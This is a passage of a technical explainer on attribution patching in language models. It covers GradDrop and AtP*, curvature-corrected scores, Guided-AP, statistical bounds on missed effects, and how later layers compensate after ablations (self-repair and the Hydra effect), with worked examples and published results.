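GradDrop also cannot help when the gradient is close to zero along every path. Saturated attention causes this for queries and keys, the vectors that determine a head's attention weights. Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing those weights exactly, which they call the QK fix. Their AtP* method combines the QK fix with GradDrop. This is simple to do because the recomputed attention weights stay the same for every drop and only the gradient changes.

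### Evidence from Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They examined MLP neurons and, separately, the query, key, value and output of every attention head, treating each component at each token position as a separate node. They mainly measured how many forward passes it took to find and verify the nodes with the largest true effects, including the compute used to calculate the scores.

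On single pairs of prompts, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged. The benefit was clearest for neurons. For attention nodes, most of the improvement came from the QK fix.

GradDrop's benefit has to be weighed against the extra backward passes it requires up front. One of Kramár and colleagues' summary measures gives similar weight to finding the top few nodes, the top hundred and the top thousand. On this measure, adding GradDrop to the QK fix made the method look worse, because all the backward passes must run before the first node is verified, even when only the top few are wanted. GradDrop helped more when the goal was to find every top node. When Kramár and colleagues required only 90% of them, they found that the false negatives remaining in AtP* were a small minority of nodes.

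The prompts in these tests differed in one controlled detail, such as the name of a city, which might make the effects unusually easy to estimate. Another test therefore used a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text. Both the plain linear score and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on that pair.

GradDrop helped less when scores were averaged over many pairs, because a component missed on one pair often scores high enough on others to make up for it. The tests used the indirect object identification pairs and 100 pairs where the model must choose between "a" and "an".

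On indirect object identification, AtP* did notably worse when the experiment put clean activations into the contrasting run (denoising) than when it did the reverse. Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this.

The evidence comes from one family of models and a small set of prompts, and it concerns rankings only. Kramár and colleagues didn't assess how closely the scores matched the sizes of the true effects. Later papers have added little:

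- Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their comparison of methods because it works at a different granularity.
- *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which studies models that send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, uses the linear score as a baseline without the QK fix or GradDrop.
- Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did test GradDrop, on heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail, and it was barely better than the plain linear score (0.665 against 0.650, where 0.5 is chance).

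The evidence for GradDrop still comes mostly from the original experiments. They make it credible that the method raises the scores of some badly underrated neurons on a single pair of prompts, but they don't show that it finds most cancelling components.

### When to use it

Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop only for single pairs of prompts:

| What is being ranked | Prompts | Recommended method |
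|---|---|---|
| Attention nodes or neurons | One pair | AtP* (QK fix and GradDrop) |
| Attention nodes | Many pairs | Linear score with the QK fix |
| Neurons | Many pairs | Plain linear score |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Either | Ordinary activation patching |

They are less confident that a linear estimate will hold for whole layers. If ordinary patching would take too many runs, they suggest patching nodes in groups. For one pair of prompts, the groups can be fixed blocks, and the search can start with the blocks that have the largest effects. For many pairs, they suggest random subsets, because the number of runs then doesn't grow with every pair added.

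They also leave GradDrop out when scoring the connections between components. Scoring each connection separately already shows where a component's opposing effects go, so GradDrop adds less. It would also multiply much of the computation by up to (L + 1)/2.

How much checking is needed depends on which errors matter. If missing an important component would be a serious problem, the AtP* paper recommends also computing the upper bound from random subsets. If false positives do no harm, researchers can sometimes skip verification. That seems unwise with GradDrop, though, because it can give a high score to a component that has no total effect.

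### Other ways of keeping opposite signs apart

GradDrop wasn't the first method to deal with cancelling contributions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which explains a network's output by comparing its activations with those on a reference input. For each neuron, DeepLIFT can split the difference between the two inputs into a positive part Δ⁺ and a negative part Δ⁻, and score the parts separately. One of its rules, RevealCancel, measures the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes, and takes the average. For a neuron with activation function f and reference input z₀,

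effect of Δ⁺ = ½[f(z₀ + Δ⁺) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z₀ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(z₀ + Δ⁻)].

The effect of Δ⁻ has the same form with the two parts swapped.

Suppose the neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let z₀ = 0, Δ⁺ = 3 and Δ⁻ = −4. The net input is −1, so the output and gradient are both zero. A gradient-based score would therefore be zero for both parts, making them look irrelevant. RevealCancel gives them +1.5 and −1.5, which add up to the true change of zero but show that the two parts opposed each other.

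RevealCancel solves a different problem from GradDrop: it separates several inputs whose effects cancel at one neuron. If a single component has opposing effects through different neurons, DeepLIFT still adds them into one score, where they can cancel.

Separating the signs completely can also make the scores a poor explanation of the output. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) points out that DeepLIFT's positive and negative scores can still influence each other as they pass backward through linear layers. In the paper's test without this mixing, the scores converged to a pattern that hardly depended on the later layers.

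A more recent approach takes absolute values before adding up the paths. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, in which each edge is the linear effect of one feature on another or on an output logit. These graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers at Anthropic prune them in four steps:

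1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the weights of each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1.
3. Multiply the weights along every path from a node to the output logits, and add up the results to get the node's influence. If A is the matrix of weights, this means computing A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
4. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

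After step 1, opposing paths can only add. Suppose a feature has a direct edge of −5.0 to a logit and a second path through another feature, whose edge to the logit is +4.95. If the graph has no other edges, the two edges into the logit become 0.503 and 0.497, and the edge between the features becomes 1. The first feature's influence is then 0.503 + 0.497 × 1 = 1, the maximum, although the signed sum is only −0.05. Unlike with GradDrop, adding unrelated layers doesn't dilute this result. But the influence would also be 1 if the two effects cancelled exactly, so it too can overrate a component that has no total effect.

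Influence tracks the results of ablation fairly well. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the change in the second feature when the first was ablated. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

Taking absolute values of edge weights would still miss the component whose effects cancel through two heads in one layer, because each weight is already a sum over all the attention heads that connect the edge's two ends. If one head contributes +3 and another −3, the edge weight is zero before pruning begins.

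Both GradDrop and the influence measure also discard the direction of an effect, so a high score doesn't show whether a component supports the model's answer or opposes it. This can matter when researchers use scores to assemble a circuit, a set of components meant to reproduce a behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares its scoring method, GIM, with others on two measures of circuit quality. GIM had the highest average at every model size on the measure that keeps the signs of the scores, but only matched a leading alternative on the one that uses absolute values. The paper suggests that GIM may be better at telling positive from negative contributions, an advantage that is lost when the signs are removed.

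## Correcting the score with curvature or exact measurements

GradDrop changes which paths the score adds up, so its result can rank components but isn't an estimate of the total effect. Two methods published in 2026 try to estimate the total effect more accurately. One adds a term for the curvature that the linear score leaves out. The other, Guided-AP, actually patches a few components and uses the errors this reveals in their scores to adjust the scores of the rest. When neither method is accurate enough, a statistical test can still bound how large a missed effect could be.

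### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the linear score. With δ = a′ − a,

corrected score = ∇F(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how quickly the gradient changes along the patch. If later layers respond less and less as the patch grows, this term adjusts for it. The remaining error is of the order of the cube of the patch's size.

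Computing the term doesn't require writing out H:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient g, and keep the computation graph in memory.
2. Differentiate the single number g · δ with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

The component from the earlier example has a direct effect of −5.0 and a true indirect effect of +4.5, which the gradient overstates as +4.95, so its linear score is −0.05. If the error is purely quadratic, the curvature term is −0.45 and the corrected score is −0.5, which equals the total effect. If the true indirect effect were +5.0 instead, the term would be +0.05 and the corrected score would be zero, which is also correct. GradDrop gives the component the same score in both cases. The correction can also find a component whose effects cancel through two heads in one layer, which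 GradDrop misses at any depth.

The curvature correction depends on the error being roughly quadratic. In the toy network from the first section, layer two responds to the change until the stream falls to 2, then stops responding. The metric is a straight line on either side of that point, so its second derivative at the clean activation is zero. The correction therefore leaves the score at −4, although the true effect is −3. Real models mostly use smoother functions, but a response that switches off partway through a patch causes a similar error.

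The multi-step version reduces this problem. It splits the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

corrected score = Σ from k = 1 to K of [∇F(a_k) · δ/K + ½ δᵀH(a_k)δ/K²], with a_k = a + (k − 1)δ/K.

If the metric is smooth, the bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K², so five steps shrink it 25-fold. The toy network isn't smooth, but the gradients at its five steps of −0.4 are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of −3.2, much closer to −3.

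### The reliability score

The error estimate that Zhang and Wang divide by the linear score to flag unreliable components is this curvature term. They call the ratio a reliability score, although it is high when the linear score is *un*reliable:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |linear score|.

If R is close to 1, the omitted term is about as large as the score and could change its size or sign. In the running example, R = 0.45/0.05 = 9. A component with the same indirect effect but no direct effect would have the same error of 0.45 but a linear score of 4.95, so its R would be 0.09. The paper's threshold of 0.3 flags the near-cancelling component but not the other one.

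But a component that does almost nothing can also have a high R. A linear score of 0.0001 with a curvature term of 0.0009 also gives an R of 9. The absolute size of the curvature term distinguishes the two cases, since 0.0009 is too small to matter but 0.45 could be large enough. Ranking components by the corrected score therefore seems more useful for finding cancellation than flagging them by R.

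In a test on Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the scores that were off by more than half. But it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The reliability score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, which suggests that many of the false alarms come from components whose effects are too small to matter.

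Flagging also saves no compute over the one-step correction, because R requires the same Hessian-vector product. It makes sense only when the next step takes more compute, such as a real patch or several correction steps.

### How well the correction works

The correction partly fixes a false negative in GPT-2 small. L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4) detects repeated names in indirect object identification. Real patching gives it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but its linear score of 0.174 ranks 27th. One correction step raises the score to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so the curvature term recovers only 39% of the missing effect. The head's R of 1.32 also flags it correctly, though the actual error is 3.4 times the linear score.

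Zhang and Wang attribute the miss to the large change in the head's activation and to a nonlinear interaction with the swapped names, so cancellation may not be the cause. They don't report any test on components known to have cancelling effects, so the case for the correction for such components is based on the mathematics.

Their main comparison measures the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

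| Model and task | Linear score | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object identification | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object identification | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object identification | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled with one step. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation at the clean activation, so the correction overshot. Five steps fixed the overshoot but left most of the original error.

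In theory, more steps should bring the estimate arbitrarily close to the true effect, and so should more points in integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at many points along the patch. Yet on Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 18.47% with 35 points, slightly worse than the 17.26% with ten. Some of the error probably has another source, which the paper doesn't identify. The small improvement on factual completion is another reason not to assume that the second-order term accounts for most of the error on every task.

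The comparison leaves out AtP*, but an appendix includes it in a smaller one on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, the error was 4.4% for the linear score, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the curvature correction. For neurons patched before their activation function, the errors were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. These results are weak evidence about GradDrop, because the appendix's description of it doesn't match the original method. The appendix says that GradDrop suppresses gradients from components "whose activation region changes under perturbation" and that it takes only as much compute as a single backward pass.

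Kramár and colleagues also patched neurons *after* the activation function, where the linear score is already more accurate. For such neurons in Pythia-410M, the curvature correction reduced the median error only from 4.3% to 4.0%. Large gains for a few near-cancelling neurons might not show up in the median, but nobody seems to have looked for them.

### What the correction costs

A separate Hessian-vector product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, so correcting components one at a time takes more compute than actually patching them. The correction saves compute only if each product is used for many components.

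This is how Zhang and Wang describe their implementation. They compute one product for all components together and read off each component's part, which takes 2.8 times as long as the plain scores on Pythia-410M. However, component i's part of a joint product is

½ δᵢᵀ(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + … + Hᵢₙδₙ).

Only the term with Hᵢᵢ applies to a patch of component i alone. The other terms are interactions with components that the patch would leave untouched, and they can be large. In Qwen3-8B on indirect object identification, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of a head's interactions (the root of their summed squares) with the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152.

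Multiplying each component's δ by +1 or −1 at random is a partial remedy, because the interactions average out over many products while the component's own term stays the same. But the noise in each product grows with the interactions, so a large model may need many products. The multi-step version also needs separate intermediate runs for each component to keep it isolated. Real patches are the better choice for a short list of suspicious components.

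### Guided-AP: learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses real patches to correct scores that it never checks. On a single prompt, with a budget of 256 patches per layer, it works as follows:

1. Compute all linear scores, sort the components by absolute score and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen components from each group, 64 in all, and record each error (true effect minus linear score).
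3. Spend the other 192 patches on the components with the largest absolute scores.
4. Add the median of the 64 errors to every score that remains unmeasured.

The shift helps because many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. The sample must be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead used all 256 patches on the highest-scoring components and took the median of those errors, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

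They tested the method on MLP neurons, using indirect object identification, factual completion and subject-verb agreement tasks. It reduced the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same running time to verify the highest scores. The 256 patches covered only 1% of the neurons in each layer of the largest model.

This version of Guided-AP does very little for a near-cancelling component, though. In a Gemma layer with 14,336 neurons, each neuron has a 0.4% chance of being in the random sample, and a score near zero keeps it out of the verification step. A neuron missed by both gets the same shift as every other unmeasured neuron, which is the median error. Most neurons have tiny effects and tiny errors, so the median is too small to supply the −0.45 correction that the running example needs.

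An appendix compares the method with AtP* and the curvature correction in Gemma-2-9B, on 30 groups of prompts per task. The error here is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects:

| Method | Indirect object | Factual | Agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score only | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% | 0.3 |
| Patch the highest linear scores | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 1.3–2.6 |
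| Patch the highest AtP* scores | 1.286% | 1.721% | 0.898% | 2.6–3.5 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.321% | 1.758% | 1.029% | 18.7–18.8 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patch every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

In this test, AtP* only chose which neurons to patch, and the rest kept their plain linear scores. Its choice improved the error by at most 0.011 percentage points. Such a small gain would fit with near-cancelling neurons being rare on these prompts, but the error is a total over thousands of neurons and would barely change even if GradDrop corrected the score of an important one. Recall is more informative. Patching the neurons with the highest linear scores found nearly all of the ten largest true effects, so severe false negatives among the neurons with the largest effects must have been uncommon.

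The table also confirms that correcting individual neurons with curvature is slow. With four steps, correcting 256 neurons took about 132 seconds per layer, longer than actually patching all 14,336. The implementation of the Hessian-vector products may explain part of this gap, but it would have to be far faster to change the conclusion.

A second version of Guided-AP is more promising for handling cancellation because it learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. If the example component's error is about −0.45 on every prompt, then on a prompt where its effects don't cancel, its linear score might be −3.0 and its true effect −3.45. Patching the component on that prompt would reveal the error, and adding −0.45 to its score of −0.05 on the original prompt would give the correct −0.5.

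Zhang and colleagues applied the learned corrections only to each attention head's average effect over many prompts, not to its effect on individual prompts. The error in these averages fell by 75–79% on factual completion but rose by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect biased sampling, because the method patches heads in order of their linear scores and so learns their errors mostly from prompts where those scores are high. If the error is different when the score is near zero, the correction can mislead. The method also never patches many of the heads, which keep their uncorrected averages. On factual completion, it patched only 13% of heads in one model and 18% in the other.

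### Bounding the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues calculate their upper bound on missed effects from real patches of random subsets, so cancellation in the gradient can't mislead it. The steps are:

1. Put each node into a subset with a small probability p, independently of the others. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect.
2. Repeat this m times with new subsets.
3. For each node, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it. The difference estimates the node's own effect.
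4. For every node outside the top of the ranking (the top 1,024 in the paper's tests), find the smallest effect size that the data rule out at the chosen confidence level. The largest of these values is the bound.

Each run provides information about every node, because a node is either in the subset or not. For step 4, write d for the difference in averages, s₊ and s₋ for the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₊ and n₋ for their sizes. To test whether a node's effect could be as large as θ, the method computes

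t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋).

A large t rules out θ. For example, with p = 0.03 and 10,000 runs, about 300 subsets contain a given node. If both standard deviations are 2.6, the denominator of t is about 0.15. For a node with d = 0.1, the data rule out effects above roughly 0.1 + 2.33 × 0.15 = 0.45 at 99% confidence. Four times as many runs would lower this bound to about 0.28.

On a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that the bound detected the largest real false negative reasonably early. Over many pairs, the test took far less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on every pair. The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and the estimates are nearly unbiased.

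Interactions between nodes violate the last assumption. Suppose that the effect of patching a set of nodes is the sum of their separate effects I(n), plus a term σ(n, m) for each pair. This term is whatever the two patches do together beyond the sum of what they do separately. Subsets with and without node n contain every other node equally often, so the other nodes' own effects, and the interactions among them, drop out of the difference on average. What remains is n's effect and its interactions with the nodes that happen to be in the same subset:

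expected estimate = I(n) + p · Σ over m ≠ n of σ(n, m).

For the component with a total effect of −0.5, one later neuron could supply the whole +4.5 that offsets the direct effect. When a subset contains both the component and that neuron, the experimenter has fixed the neuron at its value from the other prompt, so it can't respond and the +4.5 disappears. The interaction is therefore −4.5. With p = 0.03, the expected estimate is −0.5 − 0.135 = −0.635, which is 27% too large in magnitude. Spreading the response over a thousand neurons gives the same result, because on average 3% of it is missing.

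Self-repair biases the estimate in the same way, since patching some of the components that would compensate prevents them from doing so. This makes the bound too high, which is fairly harmless for a test meant to catch missed effects.

Other interactions make the bound too low. Suppose a node has an effect of −2 that passes through a chain of 20 other nodes, and patching any one of them blocks the signal completely. The node's patch then matters only if none of the 20 is in the same subset. With p = 0.03, this happens 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so the estimate is about −1.09. The pairwise formula gives −0.8 because it is only an approximation when many nodes interact. With enough runs, the test could confidently rule out an effect of magnitude 1.5 for a node whose real effect has magnitude 2. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines how interactions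 can complicate single-component patching too.

A smaller p reduces both kinds of bias but makes the estimates noisier. Lowering it from 0.03 to 0.01 would raise the magnitude of the estimate for the 20-node chain from 1.09 to 1.64. But only 100 of the 10,000 subsets would then contain the node, so matching the original precision would take about three times as many runs. Kramár and colleagues tried only these two values after finding that larger ones consistently did worse, and left smaller ones to future work.

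## How much later layers compensate after an ablation

All these methods estimate the total effect of a real ablation. Self-repair often makes that effect smaller than the component's original contribution, and experiments on several models have measured the difference.

### Compensatory effect and self-repair

The usual measures of how much later components compensate come from two papers. Both define a component's direct effect as the amount it adds to a token's logit. This is positive for a component that supports the token, and ablating the component removes roughly that amount.

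McGrath and colleagues measure what happens in the later layers:

compensatory effect = Σ over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it).

Extra support for the token and weaker opposition to it count the same in this sum. A layer adds 0.2 if its contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.5, or from −0.4 to −0.2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from the ablated head and the final logit:

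self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head added. If all direct effects use the clean run's normalization scale, self-repair equals the compensatory effect plus the contribution from the change in that scale.

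Self-repair is also the total effect minus the direct effect, which in an additive network is the indirect effect. The component from the earlier examples, with a direct effect of −5.0 and an indirect effect of +4.5, has a self-repair of 4.5, or 90% of the size of its direct effect. Strong self-repair in such a network means that the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

The sign of self-repair has to be read together with the sign of the direct effect:

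| Head adds | Logit changes by | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Repair that overshoots |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that opposed the token |

Rushing and Nanda use the term downstream breakage for cases where a head supported the token and later components do worse without it. In the toy network from the first section, for example, layer one's direct contribution was 2, but removing it caused a drop of 3 because layer two depended on it.

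Removing a head can have both effects at once. If it causes a loss of 0.4 through later components that depended on the head's output and a gain of 0.4 through others that compensate, the measured self-repair is zero. A low value therefore doesn't mean that little compensation took place.

### Whole layers: the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. They used the 1,209 prompts of the Counterfact dataset, whose correct completions are facts such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured the logit of the intact model's most likely token relative to the average logit. On every prompt, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn at the last token position, replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They averaged the results over 15 such replacements because single replacements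 gave noisy results.

They expected the effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since ablation also removes the layer's input to later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. The two effects were also poorly correlated, except in late layers.

McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew substantially while those of the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers, which had been lowering the token's logit, lowered it less. They named the growth in later attention the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They concede that the name is a little inaccurate, because sometimes only one head grows and the model still ends up worse off on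 average.

They then measured the compensatory effect for every layer and prompt, and fitted a straight line relating it to the direct effect of the ablated layer. The fit was best at attention layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation was from one prompt to the next, while its completeness depends on the slope of the line, which was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a middle layer that had added 2.0 to the logit would thus lower the logit by about 0.6.

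Early and late layers didn't fit this pattern. Ablating an early layer has a large total effect, but the layer has almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

The kind of response also changed with depth. When earlier layers were ablated, most of the response came from later attention layers. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers opposing the token less. The paper's most striking figure, 92%, therefore comes from a layer where hardly any other attention layer grew.

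These results come from one model and one kind of prompt. Each ablation also removed a whole layer, and a less drastic change might have produced a more regular response.

### Single heads

Rushing and Nanda tested that possibility on ordinary text by ablating one attention head at a time in Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. The text came from The Pile, on which Pythia was trained. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for the others. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect on the logit of the correct next token. Since a typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

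Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, so self-repair does not require factual prompts or the removal of a whole layer. It appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows them and only the final normalization can compensate.

The response to these smaller ablations was still irregular. On average, repair was incomplete, and it differed so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject any rule of the form "late heads are 70% repaired". It also differed between tokens for the same head. Heads L22H11 and L20H6 in Pythia-410M were partly repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. In the latter case, the model predicted the correct token better without the head. For another head, L20H14, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the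 direct effect, even on tokens where the direct effect was large. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair this head almost completely.

This variation makes percentages hard to interpret. If a head adds 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit rises by 0.19 when the head is ablated, self-repair is 0.2, or 2,000% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda did report a percentage for the part of self-repair due to normalization, but they kept only the tokens with the highest direct effects and capped each token's value between 0% and 100%, and they warn that these choices affect the result. So no figure for single heads is comparable to the 70% for whole layers.

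### Repair in larger and newer models

The most careful recent measurement is by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They compared six Pythia models on indirect object identification. All six were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in the results. In each model, they ranked the heads that retrieve the correct name by direct effect, then set the outputs of the top ones to zero until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They matched the models this way because removing the same number of heads from each would have done very different amounts of damage. They measured the logit difference between the two names, averaged over 2,000 new prompts.

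| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the model favoured the correct name slightly *more* after the ablation. The three smaller models repaired more than they lost, while the largest repaired about a third of the loss. The share repaired also depends on how much the ablation removes. Ablating ten heads in each model removed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, and later layers repaired about 80% of that in the 410M model and 29% in the 12B model.

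Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between, and from 41% in the smallest OPT model they tested to 98% in the largest.

The Chinchilla model is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, yet it restored some 70% of the loss in its middle layers, so large models don't necessarily repair little. The two experiments differ in the task, the size of the ablated part and the replacement value, and any of these might matter more than the number of parameters. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a trend in the other direction. It describes ablations of the five strongest induction heads in several models. These heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current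 token. The ablation destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' in-context gain, the benefit they draw from earlier text, and the losses were smallest in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%). But a small loss doesn't prove self-repair, because other heads may already have been doing the same work in the intact model.

To test how much compensation and breakage offset each other in the net figures, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablations while holding two groups of later heads at their clean outputs: those that normally respond by supporting the correct name more, and those that normally suppress it. In Pythia-2.8B, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.48 to 1.77, twice the direct contribution removed. In the 12B model, it grew from 0.58 to 1.02. Some of the increase may come from holding the heads fixed, since this affects whatever comes after them. Still, the result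 suggests that the 46% repair in the 2.8B model is a much larger compensation minus considerable downstream breakage.

In more recent models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*) found units whose contributions shift to offset the loss of an earlier signal. They argue, however, that these units were already opposing the signal and merely stop when it disappears.

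### Why a model would compensate at all

Nobody removes parts of a language model in normal use, so the ability to withstand their removal looks like a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues point out.

The first proposed explanation was dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues attribute this hypothesis to the researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. Regularly removing parts of a model's computation during training would favor the development of substitutes. But the Chinchilla model was trained without any dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it.

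Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence against even that weaker claim in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, they found that each layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between the two outputs was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the opposing part of the next layer's output changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which would help to restore it.

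GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to the dropout in the models' designs. If dropout encouraged compensation in general, we would expect these families to show the most. However, they differ from the other five in more than dropout. GPT-2's heads do show self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's measure, so opposition between adjacent layers can't explain all self-repair.

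McGrath and colleagues offer their own conjecture, "natural dropout", but present no test of it. The idea is that if gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, a network's performance will drop less if it has substitutes, even if they are useless afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation in which self-repair has no purpose at all. Under the *iterative inference* hypothesis, each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the final prediction and tries to reduce its error. Applied to a task such as copying a name, it works like this:

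1. An early component writes a signal that the task needs doing.
2. Several later heads are able to do it. The earliest one that reads the signal does the task and writes that it is done.
3. The other heads read this second signal and stay inactive.
4. If an experimenter ablates the head that did the task, the second signal never appears, and the next capable head does the task instead.

Some of their experiments fit this account. They added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads, then ran the head again. Some heads, such as L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, then contributed less, as if the task were already complete, and the reduction grew with the amount added. When they gave the backup heads for indirect object identification the stream that the main heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes do this without any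 intervention.

Other evidence is less favourable to the hypothesis. Some heads contributed *more* when they read their own output. Rushing and Nanda also note, from informal observation, that later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that such basic operations may have dedicated heads, and that operations requiring several components in sequence may be too complex to repeat in later layers. The small losses in GPT-2 medium and large after five induction heads were ablated may count against this observation, unless they reflect simple redundancy. The hypothesis seems most plausible for simple tasks that many heads can do, such as copying a name.

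Part of self-repair may be a side effect of ablation, which can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. The model's behaviour in that state needn't reflect anything it learned to do. The contribution of the final normalization looks like such a side effect. But if compensation were only a reaction to disturbance, it should depend mainly on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing ablations with equally large changes unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the change.

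### What compensation means for linear scores

Attribution patching tries to predict the effect of an ablation after later layers have compensated, so even a perfect estimate would give a compensated component a low score. For example, ablating the head that adds 0.5 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.2. A perfect estimate would rank this head below one that adds 0.3 and has no self-repair, although the first head contributes more to the intact model's prediction.

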